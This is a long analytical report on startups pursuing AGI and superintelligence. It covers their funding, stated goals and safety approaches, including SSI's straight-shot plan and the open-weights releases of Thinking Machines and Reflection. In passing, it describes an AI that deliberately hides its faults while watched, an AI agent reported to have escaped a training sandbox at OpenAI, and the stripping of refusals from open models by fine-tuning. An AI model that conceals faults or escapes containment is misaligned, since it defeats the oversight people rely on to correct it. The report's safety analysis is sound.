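# Startups Founded to Build Artificial General Intelligence Within Years: Their Goals, Their Timelines and What These Mean for Safety

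## The companies, their money and what they mean by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, most intellectual work at a human level. Since 2024, researchers have left OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other large laboratories to start companies that pursue AGI or something beyond it. Investors have given several of these companies a billion dollars or more before they had anything to sell. Journalists and investors call these companies neolabs. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in several, defines a neolab as a startup that works towards long-term technical breakthroughs and whose founders typically come from leading AI companies or universities. The firm counts more than 40 neolabs and estimates their funding at about $40 billion.

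### What they say they are building

Some neolabs say their goal is not just AGI but superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An AGI could do the job of an accountant or a programmer, while a superintelligence would be better than any accountant, programmer or physicist alive. There is no agreed test for either AGI or superintelligence.

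Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024. The company says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and that superintelligence "is within reach". The statement gives no date, does not use the term AGI and does not describe what the finished system could do. *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the goal as a system that can do everything people can do without threatening them. By the definitions above, that would be AGI, which is less capable than the superintelligence in the company's name.

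Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, gives its mission in *Inkling* (2026), the announcement of its first model, as "to build AI that extends human will and judgment". This mission doesn't specify a level of ability. A model well short of human level could fulfil it, but a superintelligence would fail to if it took decisions out of people's hands. Discovery Loop, the newest of the large neolabs, wants AI that can "solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering", according to its chief executive in *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). This goal lists subjects without mentioning general ability, although work in one of them, machine learning, produces better AI.

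Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, writes that the stated mission of neolabs in general is superintelligence. This is true of SSI and of Ineffable Intelligence, the London company Kahn was covering, but Thinking Machines and Discovery Loop do not include that goal in their own wording.

The frontier is the level of the few most capable AI models at a given time, so it moves. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts about six of these companies, offers a workable test: a company has reached the frontier when one of its models ranks in the top five on a recognised index or, if it releases nothing, when reporting and independent experts credibly place it there. A timeline is an estimate of when a stated level of AI will exist, and a useful one gives a range with probabilities. FutureSearch's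 median forecast for SSI's first frontier model is April 2031, with an interval from November 2027 to July 2039. This is a timeline for catching up with competitors, not for AGI, which might come well before or well after SSI catches up.

In 2026 the most capable models come from the established labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models work as agents, often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. They also do a growing share of the labs' own research. Because the labs keep improving their models, a startup that took three years to match today's would still be three years behind. Radical Ventures lists this among the main risks of investing in neolabs. It cites Magic and Poolside, two earlier startups that the established labs overtook with their own coding tools.

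### Researchers who leave to found rivals

According to Kahn, DeepMind was the first company whose main mission was to build AI that could rival or exceed human intelligence. It began in London in 2010 and later became part of Google. In 2015 Sutskever left Google to found OpenAI with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and a few other researchers. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with five colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* traces Anthropic's founding to a disagreement over safety, including how quickly to release frontier models. Radical Ventures sees these companies as setting the pattern for the neolabs, in which a team leaves an incumbent to pursue one technical thesis and aims to reach the frontier with it. OpenAI's thesis was that a large enough neural network, trained on enough data, would show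 abilities that smaller and more carefully designed systems lacked.

The present wave started with a failed attempt to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the removal. He left the following May and a month later started SSI with Daniel Levy, also of OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Fortune, 2024). Murati left OpenAI that September. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's fundamental AI research group for more than a decade (TechBriefly, 2026), left at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs. David Silver officially left DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable in January 2026. DeepMind has supplied more of these founders than any other company. Radical Ventures counts over 40, more than from the other three frontier labs combined.

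Safety is now only one of several reasons researchers leave to found startups. LeCun had clashed with Meta's leadership over the direction of research. He holds that large language models will not lead to human-level AI and is betting on world models, which predict the next state of an environment rather than the next word. Silver is betting on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Only expensive experiments can settle disputes like these, which is probably part of why researchers start companies over them.

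People leave the neolabs too. Gross left SSI in 2025. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported in November that a third of the Thinking Machines team had left, some of them for Meta.

### Who has raised what

In the table below, "disclosed" sums come from the companies or their investors, and "reported" sums come from journalists, databases or forecasters' tallies. A reported sum can still be reliable, and Kahn states Ineffable's $1.1 billion as fact. SSI's total is much less reliable.

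SSI announced a first round of $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company, which had no revenue, was in funding talks at a valuation of more than $30 billion. That spring the press reported a round of about $2 billion. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), SSI announced no round after the first until its deal with Nvidia. The two companies announced their partnership on 27 July 2026. The release, NVIDIA (2026), describes the investment as "substantial" but gives no amount. Seetharaman (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*, that it was $5 billion, citing a person briefed on the deal. Bloomberg had published the same amount earlier.

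SSI's first round and Nvidia's stake add up to $6 billion, and the 2025 round brings the total to $8 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the database PitchBook, reports more than $7 billion raised and a valuation of $32 billion. 智东西 interprets PitchBook's $7 billion as the amount SSI had raised before Nvidia invested, which would imply a total of about $12 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the known earlier rounds, which add up to $3 billion. FutureSearch attributes the mismatch to ambiguities in the structure of the latest deals and estimates a total of roughly $8 billion, which seems the best available figure. Nvidia's stake makes up more than half of that total, and neither company has confirmed its size.

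No investor is yet known to have bought shares in Thinking Machines at the valuation reported for its new funding round. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, the first account of the talks, reported that the company was seeking $1 billion or more at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. By September the company was discussing a raise of $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). In November Стаценко still described the company as preparing the round. Nvidia already held shares by then from what it called "a significant investment", for which it gave no figure.

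The younger companies' funding is more clearly documented. AMI Labs announced $1.03 billion in funding in March 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) puts its valuation at $3.5 billion before the investment. Recursive Superintelligence, which plans to have AI improve itself, came out of secrecy in May with $650 million and fewer than 30 employees, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). GV, one of its lead investors, confirms the amount in *Recursive Superintelligence*. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January and another $1 billion in October, at four times its January valuation, according to Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg for the later round.

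| Company | Founders (former employer) | Founded | Money raised | Valuation | Stated goal | Released by December 2026 | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy (OpenAI); Daniel Gross (Apple), who left in 2025 | June 2024 | About $8bn: $1bn disclosed, $7bn reported | $32bn, reported | A safe superintelligence, "within reach" | No model or product | FutureSearch; SiliconANGLE |
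| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati (OpenAI) | February 2025 | $2bn or more, reported; size of Nvidia's stake undisclosed | Talks at $40bn or more, reported | AI that extends human will and judgment | Tinker, a platform for customising models; Inkling, an open-weights model | FutureSearch; The Information |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin (Google DeepMind) | March 2024 | About $4.6bn, reported | $25bn before the latest money, reported | Frontier models with open weights | Beam 1.0, an open-weights model | FutureSearch |
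| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | $1.1bn, reported | $5bn, reported | Superintelligence through reinforcement learning | No product | Kahn |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun (Meta) | Late 2025 | $1.03bn, disclosed | $3.5bn before the money, disclosed | AI that reasons and copes with the real world, using world models | No product known | Bloomberg Government; TechBriefly |
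| Recursive Superintelligence | Richard Socher (Salesforce), Yuandong Tian (Meta) and others | About January 2026 | $650m, disclosed | $4.65bn, disclosed | Superintelligence through AI that improves itself | No product as of May | The Next Web; GV |
| Flapping Airplanes | Ben Spector, Asher Spector, Aidan Smith (no earlier employer given) | Late 2025 | $1.18bn, reported | $6bn, reported | Training AI with far less data and computing | No product as of October | Stanciuc |
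| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le (Google) | August 2026 | $1.2bn, disclosed | Undisclosed | AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering | Early results, to a few companies | Dean |

None of these goals has a target year. The eight companies have together raised nearly $20 billion, about a twentieth of the nearly $400 billion that Radical Ventures counts for the frontier labs. Smaller neolabs include Humans&, Mirendil and Noeri. Mirendil raised $200 million in June. Noeri, a company of two Stanford professors, raised $110 million in November for self-improving AI. *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) describes this AI as continually improving at a customer's own tasks, with a person approving every change.

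Discovery Loop closed its funding round days ago, helped by its founders' reputations. Dean was Google's chief scientist, and the other three founders are also long-time Google researchers. The company is a public benefit corporation, which commits it to a public purpose alongside profit. Dean describes that purpose as bringing the benefits of science and technology to the world much faster. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round. Google's parent, Alphabet, also invested, although the founders had just left Google. So did more than 200 individuals, including LeCun, who runs his own neolab.

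The closest thing the company has to a product is a system in which AI agents do AI research. Agents write code changes and experiments, the company's own software schedules and runs them, and the results feed into the next round of changes. Dean reports more than 5,000 of these automated loops and says the staff of 43 are "at least 10x as productive per person" as teams elsewhere. He doesn't specify the metrics or the teams in his post, and he was recruiting when he wrote it, so the productivity claim deserves little weight. The company's commercial plans are still undefined, according to *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026).

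FutureSearch doubts that Discovery Loop is an AGI company and expects it to use other companies' frontier models more than it builds its own. That forecast predates the December post, in which Dean mentions agents working on "our models". The company evidently has some models of its own, but it is unclear how capable they are.

### Why investors pay for companies without products

OpenAI and Anthropic both began as small groups of researchers and have made a great deal of money for their early backers. Radical Ventures describes the two as "existence proofs" that investors cite, with tens of billions of dollars in annualised revenue and valuations in the hundreds of billions. The firm concedes that most neolabs will not reach the frontier, but argues that the one that does may pay for the whole portfolio. Radical has an interest in other people believing this, but the arithmetic works under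 simple assumptions. AMI Labs' investors put in $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, so they own about 23 per cent of a company priced at $4.53 billion. If AMI will eventually be worth either $300 billion or nothing, they break even with a 1.5 per cent chance of success, ignoring the years of waiting. If later share sales halve their stake, they need 3 per cent. An investor needs very little faith in a founder to believe in odds like these, which are very hard to prove wrong.

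Scarce talent is a second reason for these prices. SSI had shown the public nothing when investors valued it at $32 billion; they were paying for the people. Discovery Loop's seed round comes to about $28 million per employee, and AMI Labs, which had about a dozen employees when it raised its money, raised more than $80 million for each. The talent also gives investors some protection, because a larger company may still want to buy a startup for its team if the research fails. Radical Ventures treats such a sale as the base case for a neolab. This protection is limited, though, because the big technology companies have mostly partnered with a lab already, and some buyers hire the researchers under arrangements that leave shareholders little or nothing.

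Some investments come with access to computing. Neolabs typically spend well over half their money on computing, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, is the most active strategic investor in the field by Radical Ventures' count. These deals can pay out in stages. In a letter of intent with OpenAI, NVIDIA (2025) proposed to invest up to $100 billion "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed", so OpenAI would not have received the money tied to data centres that never opened. Nvidia's investment in Thinking Machines came with a plan to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems. The SSI announcement also combines the investment with access to new Nvidia hardware, which together are meant to increase the company's computing tenfold, but it gives no payment schedule.

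According to 卜, Nvidia made both deals to tie star founders to its chips and keep them from competitors. Until then, SSI had relied mainly on Google's processors. The investment is partly a way for the chipmaker to win a customer, and some of the money is likely to come back as sales. A $5 billion investment from Nvidia is therefore weaker evidence about the odds of superintelligence than the same investment from a pension fund would be.

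FutureSearch argues that people who back neolabs are betting against superintelligence. If AI soon starts to improve itself, the labs with the most computing power and the best models will reach superintelligence first, and a startup that needs until the 2030s to catch up will be worth little. An investor in a neolab must therefore expect today's methods to stall and AI to transform the economy only ten or more years from now. This fits AMI Labs rather well, since LeCun says openly that language models will not lead to superintelligence. But the argument assumes too much consistency to describe investors in general. Recursive Superintelligence's backers are paying for self-improvement, whatever the company's chances against Anthropic. Several of these companies could also pay off without AGI. Flapping Airplanes plans to sell technology that makes AI cheaper to run, and its co-founder Asher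 Spector told Bloomberg that getting 10 per cent more out of each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable".

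## Superintelligence in private or in public: Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) set out to release nothing until it had built superintelligence. Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI have published models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run the models and change them. All three companies say their choice is good for safety, but they disagree about how people learn to make AI safe and who should control it.

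### The plan to release nothing

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) calls its plan a straight shot. In its founding statement, it defends the plan by arguing that safety and capability are both technical problems, so it works on them together. It also says that a company that sells nothing has no product launches to prepare, so it isn't tempted to cut its safety work short. SSI promises to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that its safety "always remains ahead".

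The commercial argument has some force, because a lab that depends on income from its models may lose customers to a competitor while it does extra testing. SSI has no customers to lose, but it does have investors. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported, without naming a source, that some of them were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. In its founding statement, SSI promises protection only from short-term pressure, and after raising billions of dollars it must expect long-term pressure too.

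The meaning of "ahead" is less clear, because safety and capability have no common unit. On a strict reading, SSI would not train a stronger system until it had shown that its safety methods would work on one. That is difficult, because the evidence has to come from weaker systems. It also conflicts with "as fast as possible" whenever safety research is slower than capability research, and SSI does not say that it would then stop. On a looser reading, SSI would train the system first and hold it back until it passed its safety tests. The established labs already promise something like this, so it would hardly set SSI apart.

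An outsider could check the promise only if SSI named the dangers it tests for, set the pass marks before training, and let someone independent run the tests and publish the results. The founding statement contains none of these commitments. By July 2026 the company had also released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). One outsider known to have seen the research is Nvidia, which invested after what it calls "rare access". But Nvidia was deciding whether to invest in a customer, and it published no findings on safety.

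In 2023, Sutskever, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems must have "strong public oversight", though they admitted that they didn't yet know how to design it. A year later, SSI's founding statement did not mention public oversight.

### Sutskever's case for and against

In the November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence. Sutskever answered "Maybe" and gave arguments for and against it.

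Sutskever's case for this approach is that competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs, and that SSI would rather stay out of the race and appear only when it is ready. Staying out also lets SSI devote nearly all its computing power and researchers' time to research, while labs with products use much of theirs to serve customers and build product features. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total at that point. Sutskever said the larger labs spread their computing power over many projects and that SSI had enough to prove its ideas.

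His first practical argument against it is that superintelligence may take longer to build than a company can wait. He also thinks it is valuable for people to see powerful AI at work. He said that an essay about what AI will do may be interesting, but watching an AI do it is "incomparable".

Patel thought the record of other engineering fields was a more important reason to release early. He could think of no other field in which people had made a product safe mostly by thinking about how to do so. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the open-source operating system Linux are harder to find, because people used these things, noticed the failures and fixed them. He didn't see why superintelligence should be different. Some of its harms may also come from how people use it, which no laboratory can observe in advance.

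Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the only question is what the company releases first. This answers just part of the objection. A straight shot lets a company give a powerful system to a few users and then to more, but it skips the step of releasing weaker systems first. Early aeroplanes carried few people, so a crash did limited harm and helped designers improve the next model. If SSI's first release is already superintelligent, its early failures could be far larger and much harder to correct.

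Patel's comparison also has a weakness, because it assumes that failures are visible. Unlike an aeroplane, a sufficiently capable AI might deliberately hide its faults by behaving well for as long as people are watching, and years of use would then reveal nothing for its developers to fix. Early release is good at exposing ordinary faults and misuse, but much less reliable at exposing faults that an AI deliberately conceals.

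Later in the interview Sutskever moved closer to Patel's position. He said that over the previous year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". He compared powerful AI to old age, which young people can discuss but can't fully imagine. In his view, most people who work on AI can't imagine its future power either, so somebody has to show it to them. Once AI feels powerful, he expects rival companies to cooperate on safety, governments and the public to want to act, and developers to become "much more paranoid". He said only that his change of mind might affect SSI's plans.

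Sutskever's view that developers grow cautious when they see what their systems can do has since gained some support. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox meant to contain it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, also reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for shared rules. However, OpenAI's caution came from seeing what its own models did. SSI has shown the public nothing in the year since the interview, although Sutskever, its chief executive, believes people come to take AI seriously when they see it.

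### A fast learner in place of a finished mind

Sutskever's confidence in a gradual release depends on an unusual idea of superintelligence. Patel summarised the common definition of AGI as a system that can do every job a human can do. Sutskever said that a human being is not an AGI by that standard, because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and learns what they need through experience. His superintelligence would also start without knowing every job, but it could learn any of them. He described it as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", eager and ignorant, that goes out and becomes a programmer or a doctor through continual learning, which is learning that continues after a model is deployed.

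Sutskever thinks today's models are poor at this because they generalise much worse than people do, meaning they apply less of what they learn to new situations. He gave the example of two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever said that current models are like a more extreme version of the first. Developers train them on every programming problem they can find, but the skill doesn't spread to other work as it would in a person.

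A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever explains this partly by the driver's own sense of how well the driving is going. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a value function, which estimates during a task how well it is likely to turn out. Without one, a system trained by reinforcement learning may take thousands of steps before it receives any signal. With one, the system can detect a wrong turn much sooner, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever regards this as a gain in efficiency, though. He sees the deeper problem as getting machines to generalise as well as people do, and he doesn't believe that a hundred times more computing would solve it. He expects machines that can learn like people to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

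He said he had many opinions about the missing principle but could not discuss them, because companies no longer share all their ideas freely. This weakens the claim that SSI is insulated from competition. Without a product, the company has no launch schedule to meet, but it still keeps secrets from its rivals, and that secrecy also keeps its ideas from safety researchers elsewhere.

A system that learns on the job is also harder to test before release. SSI could examine its 15-year-old thoroughly and still know little about the doctor it would become after two years in hospitals. For safety to remain ahead of such a system, someone has to keep checking it for as long as it is in use, which the founding statement does not cover.

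Patel also argued that copies of the learner could take different jobs and then pool what they had learned, which people can't do. The combined model might become superintelligent simply by being widely employed, without doing any research to improve itself. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible but expected competition to limit any one company's power. He thought learning a difficult field would take so much computing and experience that companies would specialise, with one excelling at litigation and another at something else. Patel replied that whichever company had the learner first could put a copy into every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his "strong intuition" was that things would go differently. Patel's argument is stronger, because specialisation makes sense if several companies reach the goal together, and Sutskever gave little reason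 to expect that.

### What the learner should care about

Sutskever thinks companies should aim for an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", meaning all beings that can feel. He argues that this may be easier to achieve than care for humans alone, because the AI will itself be sentient. He attributes people's partial empathy for animals to the brain using the same circuits to model others as it uses to model itself. Since this is the efficient way to model others, he reasons, an AI might do the same and come to care about other beings.

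This argument has several gaps. Sutskever asserted that the AI would be sentient but gave no reason. Modelling others also does not always lead to caring about them, since a good poker player models opponents closely in order to beat them. And human empathy for animals has not prevented factory farming. Sutskever granted that one might think this empathy "not big enough", which is a serious concession because humans would depend on the AI having similar empathy for them.

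Patel accepted the premise but objected to the goal. If AIs are sentient, he argued, there may eventually be trillions or quadrillions of them, and humans will be a tiny fraction of sentient life. An AI that cares about all sentient beings might then rank human interests very low, so this is a strange aim for anyone who wants people to stay in control. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion but thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to use when the time came. He added that capping the power of the strongest superintelligence would address many such worries, though he didn't know how to do it.

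The cap matters because he distrusts giving any simple goal to a very powerful system. If such a system pursued even a sensible aim single-mindedly, it might produce results that people would hate. He suggested that perhaps companies should not build an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which always pursues the same reward. People tire of one reward and move to another, and governments divide power among branches that fight each other. These comparisons are suggestive, but he offered no design for a machine that would work in either way.

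He had a stronger argument for researching safety and capability together. Alignment is hard, he said, partly because a system's grasp of human values is fragile and so is its ability to pursue them. Both could be cases of poor generalisation, in which the system learns what people want in the situations it trained on and gets it wrong elsewhere. If so, the discovery that made AI learn like a person would also remove a cause of misalignment, and SSI could improve safety and capability with the same research. This is the best argument for the company, but a system that generalises well may understand human values perfectly and still pursue something else. Better generalisation helps only if the developer has first given the system the right aims.

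Evolution seems to have done something like this. People care reliably about their standing with others, although no sense organ detects social standing and the brain has to work it out from many clues. Sutskever found it mysterious how genes could specify such a wish. He considered whether evolution does it by pointing to a fixed location in the brain, but rejected the idea because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. So he has evidence that a high-level concern can be built in, but no account of how to do it. He called SSI "an attempt" and said he was investigating promising ideas to see whether they were right, which is much more modest than saying "safety always remains ahead".

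OpenAI has since proposed a cap of its own. Constantin reports that, on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman called on AI labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. This would give the word "ahead" a meaning others could test. But OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

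OpenAI's suggested measure, perplexity, may also suit SSI badly. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text. A system that learns fast but knows little might predict text rather poorly at release, stay below the limit and then pass several thresholds while working. A cap on such a system would have to cover how fast it learns as well as what it already knows.

### The Nvidia deal and the model that has not appeared

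SSI's partnership with Nvidia in July 2026 changed its resources more than its stated plan. The company expects a tenfold increase in computing within 12 months and wrote that it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling", according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). This fits what Sutskever told Patel eight months earlier, that SSI had enough computing to test its ideas but would need more to build the very best system. The announcement suggests that at least one idea passed the company's own tests.

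Outsiders don't know what the idea is or how well it performed. SiliconANGLE wrote that Nvidia credited SSI with several significant research milestones, but Nvidia mentions none in its press release, only a "new research direction" towards a powerful and robustly aligned AI. Nvidia still describes SSI there as a straight-shot lab with one product. If Sutskever's change of mind has altered the plan, SSI has not announced it.

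For a few weeks in August, it looked as if SSI might soon release a model. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast early in the month that the company planned to release its first model in August. On 25 August Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, wrote that he had just got access to a model whose release would be the year's most important. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) notes that he didn't say whose model it was. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, said that a lab outside the top group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, but he called his information unverified rumour.

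The next day, Globes went further, describing a model that updates its weights while it reads, so that it retains new information after the conversation ends. It said SSI appeared to have solved the problems of earlier attempts, in which models lost knowledge or safety restraints as they learned. Globes relied on anonymous experts and a post by an unnamed researcher about an unnamed company's model. SSI had not released a model by the end of August, and none had been confirmed by early December. The rumours fit what Sutskever said he wanted to build, but anyone who had read the interview could have invented them.

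### The case for releasing AI along the way

Thinking Machines Lab takes roughly Patel's side of the argument about aeroplanes. In its founding statement, the company argues that the most effective safety measures combine advance research with careful real-world testing. It plans to prevent misuse of its released models, to tell the rest of the industry how to build safe systems, and to help outside alignment researchers by sharing code, datasets and model specifications, which describe how a model should behave. Products are part of the method because they show researchers how people actually use AI.

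The company also expects that what developers learn from today's models will apply to stronger ones later. It names red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and monitoring after release. This is its main disagreement with SSI, because Sutskever believes that current methods will stall and that the decisive system will learn in some other way. If he is right, ten years of experience with chatbots may be little help in controlling that system. If the strongest AI turns out to be a more capable version of today's, Thinking Machines and the established labs will have relevant experience that SSI lacks. Even if Sutskever is right, someone will need experience with early versions of the new kind of learner. SSI says it has research worth scaling, but no one outside the company can learn from it.

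In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab added an argument about power in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, which starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that much useful knowledge is local and changes constantly. A chef or a shopkeeper knows things that nobody could write into a central database. The company argues that AI can advance on its own in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and the rules are open to everyone, but that in most work it needs what people know. It therefore wants organisations to train models on their own knowledge and keep adapting them.

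It makes the same case about values. A few developers now decide how the most widely used models behave, and Thinking Machines warns that any single place where values are set "becomes a locus of power to be captured", however well its owners run it. The danger grows if AI does most valuable work by itself, because governments and companies that no longer need people's labour have less reason to care about them. Thinking Machines proposes "decentralized alignment", in which many differently trained AIs disagree, compete and learn from one another. Users would shape a model's weights directly, because the company believes prompts change a model only superficially.

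SSI's plan seems to conflict with this argument. If it succeeds, a company with just over 50 employees, by Globes' count, will have chosen what the first superintelligence cares about. Sutskever responds that several companies will probably build such systems at about the same time, and that things could go well for quite some time if the first few all care for sentient life. But he shares Thinking Machines' worry that people will lose control. He imagined a world in which everyone has an AI that earns money and argues politics for them, then sends them a short report. The person approves the report and no longer takes part in anything. His remedy, which he said he didn't like, was to connect people's brains to their AIs. Thinking Machines is working on models that people can interrupt and correct while the models work, which is a much easier remedy to test.

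Decentralised alignment protects people from one owner with bad values by giving many owners the power to choose, but some of them will choose badly. Sutskever's hopeful outcome needs only the first few powerful systems to be safe, while an open ecosystem has to survive the worst of thousands. Competition between AIs may contain the harm from a biased or dishonest model, but it is less clear that it can contain the harm from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the attack could happen before a better model prevails. Thinking Machines admits that the power to shape a model deeply is also "the power to shape it for ill", and promises research into making models safer without taking them away from their owners.

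Reflection AI, which began with coding agents, argues against concentration more bluntly. When it announced a $2 billion funding round in October 2025, it warned that a handful of closed labs could control the money, computing and talent behind AI and lock everyone else out. It wants open models good enough that developers prefer them to closed ones. It believes openness also helps safety, because independent researchers can look for risks and hold developers to account. Reflection acknowledged that wide access to capable models brings dangers and said it would evaluate its models before release.

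### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is that a release is permanent. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban a user, correct a fault or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it can't control the copies on other people's machines. Anyone with a copy can also train the model on examples of harmful requests being answered, until it no longer refuses them.

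The permanence of a release also weakens the argument that safety comes from use. Thinking Machines counts monitoring after release among its safety methods, but it can't monitor a copy that someone runs in private. The Next Web (2026) reports that customers who fine-tune the company's first model, Inkling, on its own platform own the result and carry the safety risk of what they build. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, under which anyone else can download the model and change it. Linux is only a partial precedent, because a flaw is much harder to find among a model's billions of weights than in source code that users can read and correct. Even if someone shares a correction, a person who wants the flaw has no reason to install it.

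In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines Lab accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open model. It therefore trained versions of Inkling and its smaller sibling to comply with harmful requests and tested how dangerous those versions were. The reasoning is sound, because if a model can do little harm without its safeguards, it matters much less that nobody can recall it. Outside testers concluded that the released models would not meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models or, in some areas, that their safeguards were no weaker than those of existing open models. The conclusion about safeguards is worth less because users can remove them.

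Comparing a new model with existing open models has another drawback, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten developers could each pass the test by adding only a small amount of risk, yet together add a great deal. The test also gets harder to pass as a company succeeds. A model that trails the best open models adds little to what criminals can already download, whereas one that surpasses them offers something new by definition. Thinking Machines wants its models to "compete on the frontier", and Reflection wants open models that developers choose over closed ones. If they succeed, their best defence of open release, that it adds little to existing risk, will be at its weakest.

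Open release has benefits that might justify some added risk. Researchers can study a model's internal workings without its developer's permission, and users keep access if the developer closes or changes its policy. Thinking Machines itself benefited from other developers' openness. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data from open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in Inkling's final phase of training. Yet Thinking Machines has complained that models trained on another model's outputs inherit its traits, and Inkling may have inherited some of Kimi's.

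A company can also choose how to release each model separately. It can publish the weights of a weak model, offer a stronger one only through its own servers and keep the strongest for testing. Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Axios reports that Thinking Machines is already training more powerful successors to Inkling. Inkling's release does not oblige the company to publish their weights.

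## Starting from a different kind of learner: Ineffable Intelligence, AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes

Ineffable Intelligence, AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes are pursuing alternatives to training ever larger language models on human text. Ineffable wants to build an agent that learns everything by trial and error, AMI Labs a machine that predicts the effects of its actions, and Flapping Airplanes a learner that needs far less data. If AGI depends on a design like these, progress in language models is a poor guide to when it will arrive, and safety methods developed for language models may not work on it.

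### The case against human data

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. In post-training, people often rate its answers, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers they like. David Silver, Ineffable's founder, thinks this limits a model to what people already know. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates his concern with a game of Go from 2016. AlphaGo, the program Silver's team built at DeepMind, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators were sure was a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to winning the game. If those experts had rated AlphaGo's moves during training, they might have taught it never to play that one.

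Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the general argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They wrote that developers had used up most of the data that could still improve a strong model, or soon would. That data also lacks theorems and inventions that nobody has thought of yet. A model can also inherit people's mistakes. One trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. People got past such ideas by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think AI must do the same.

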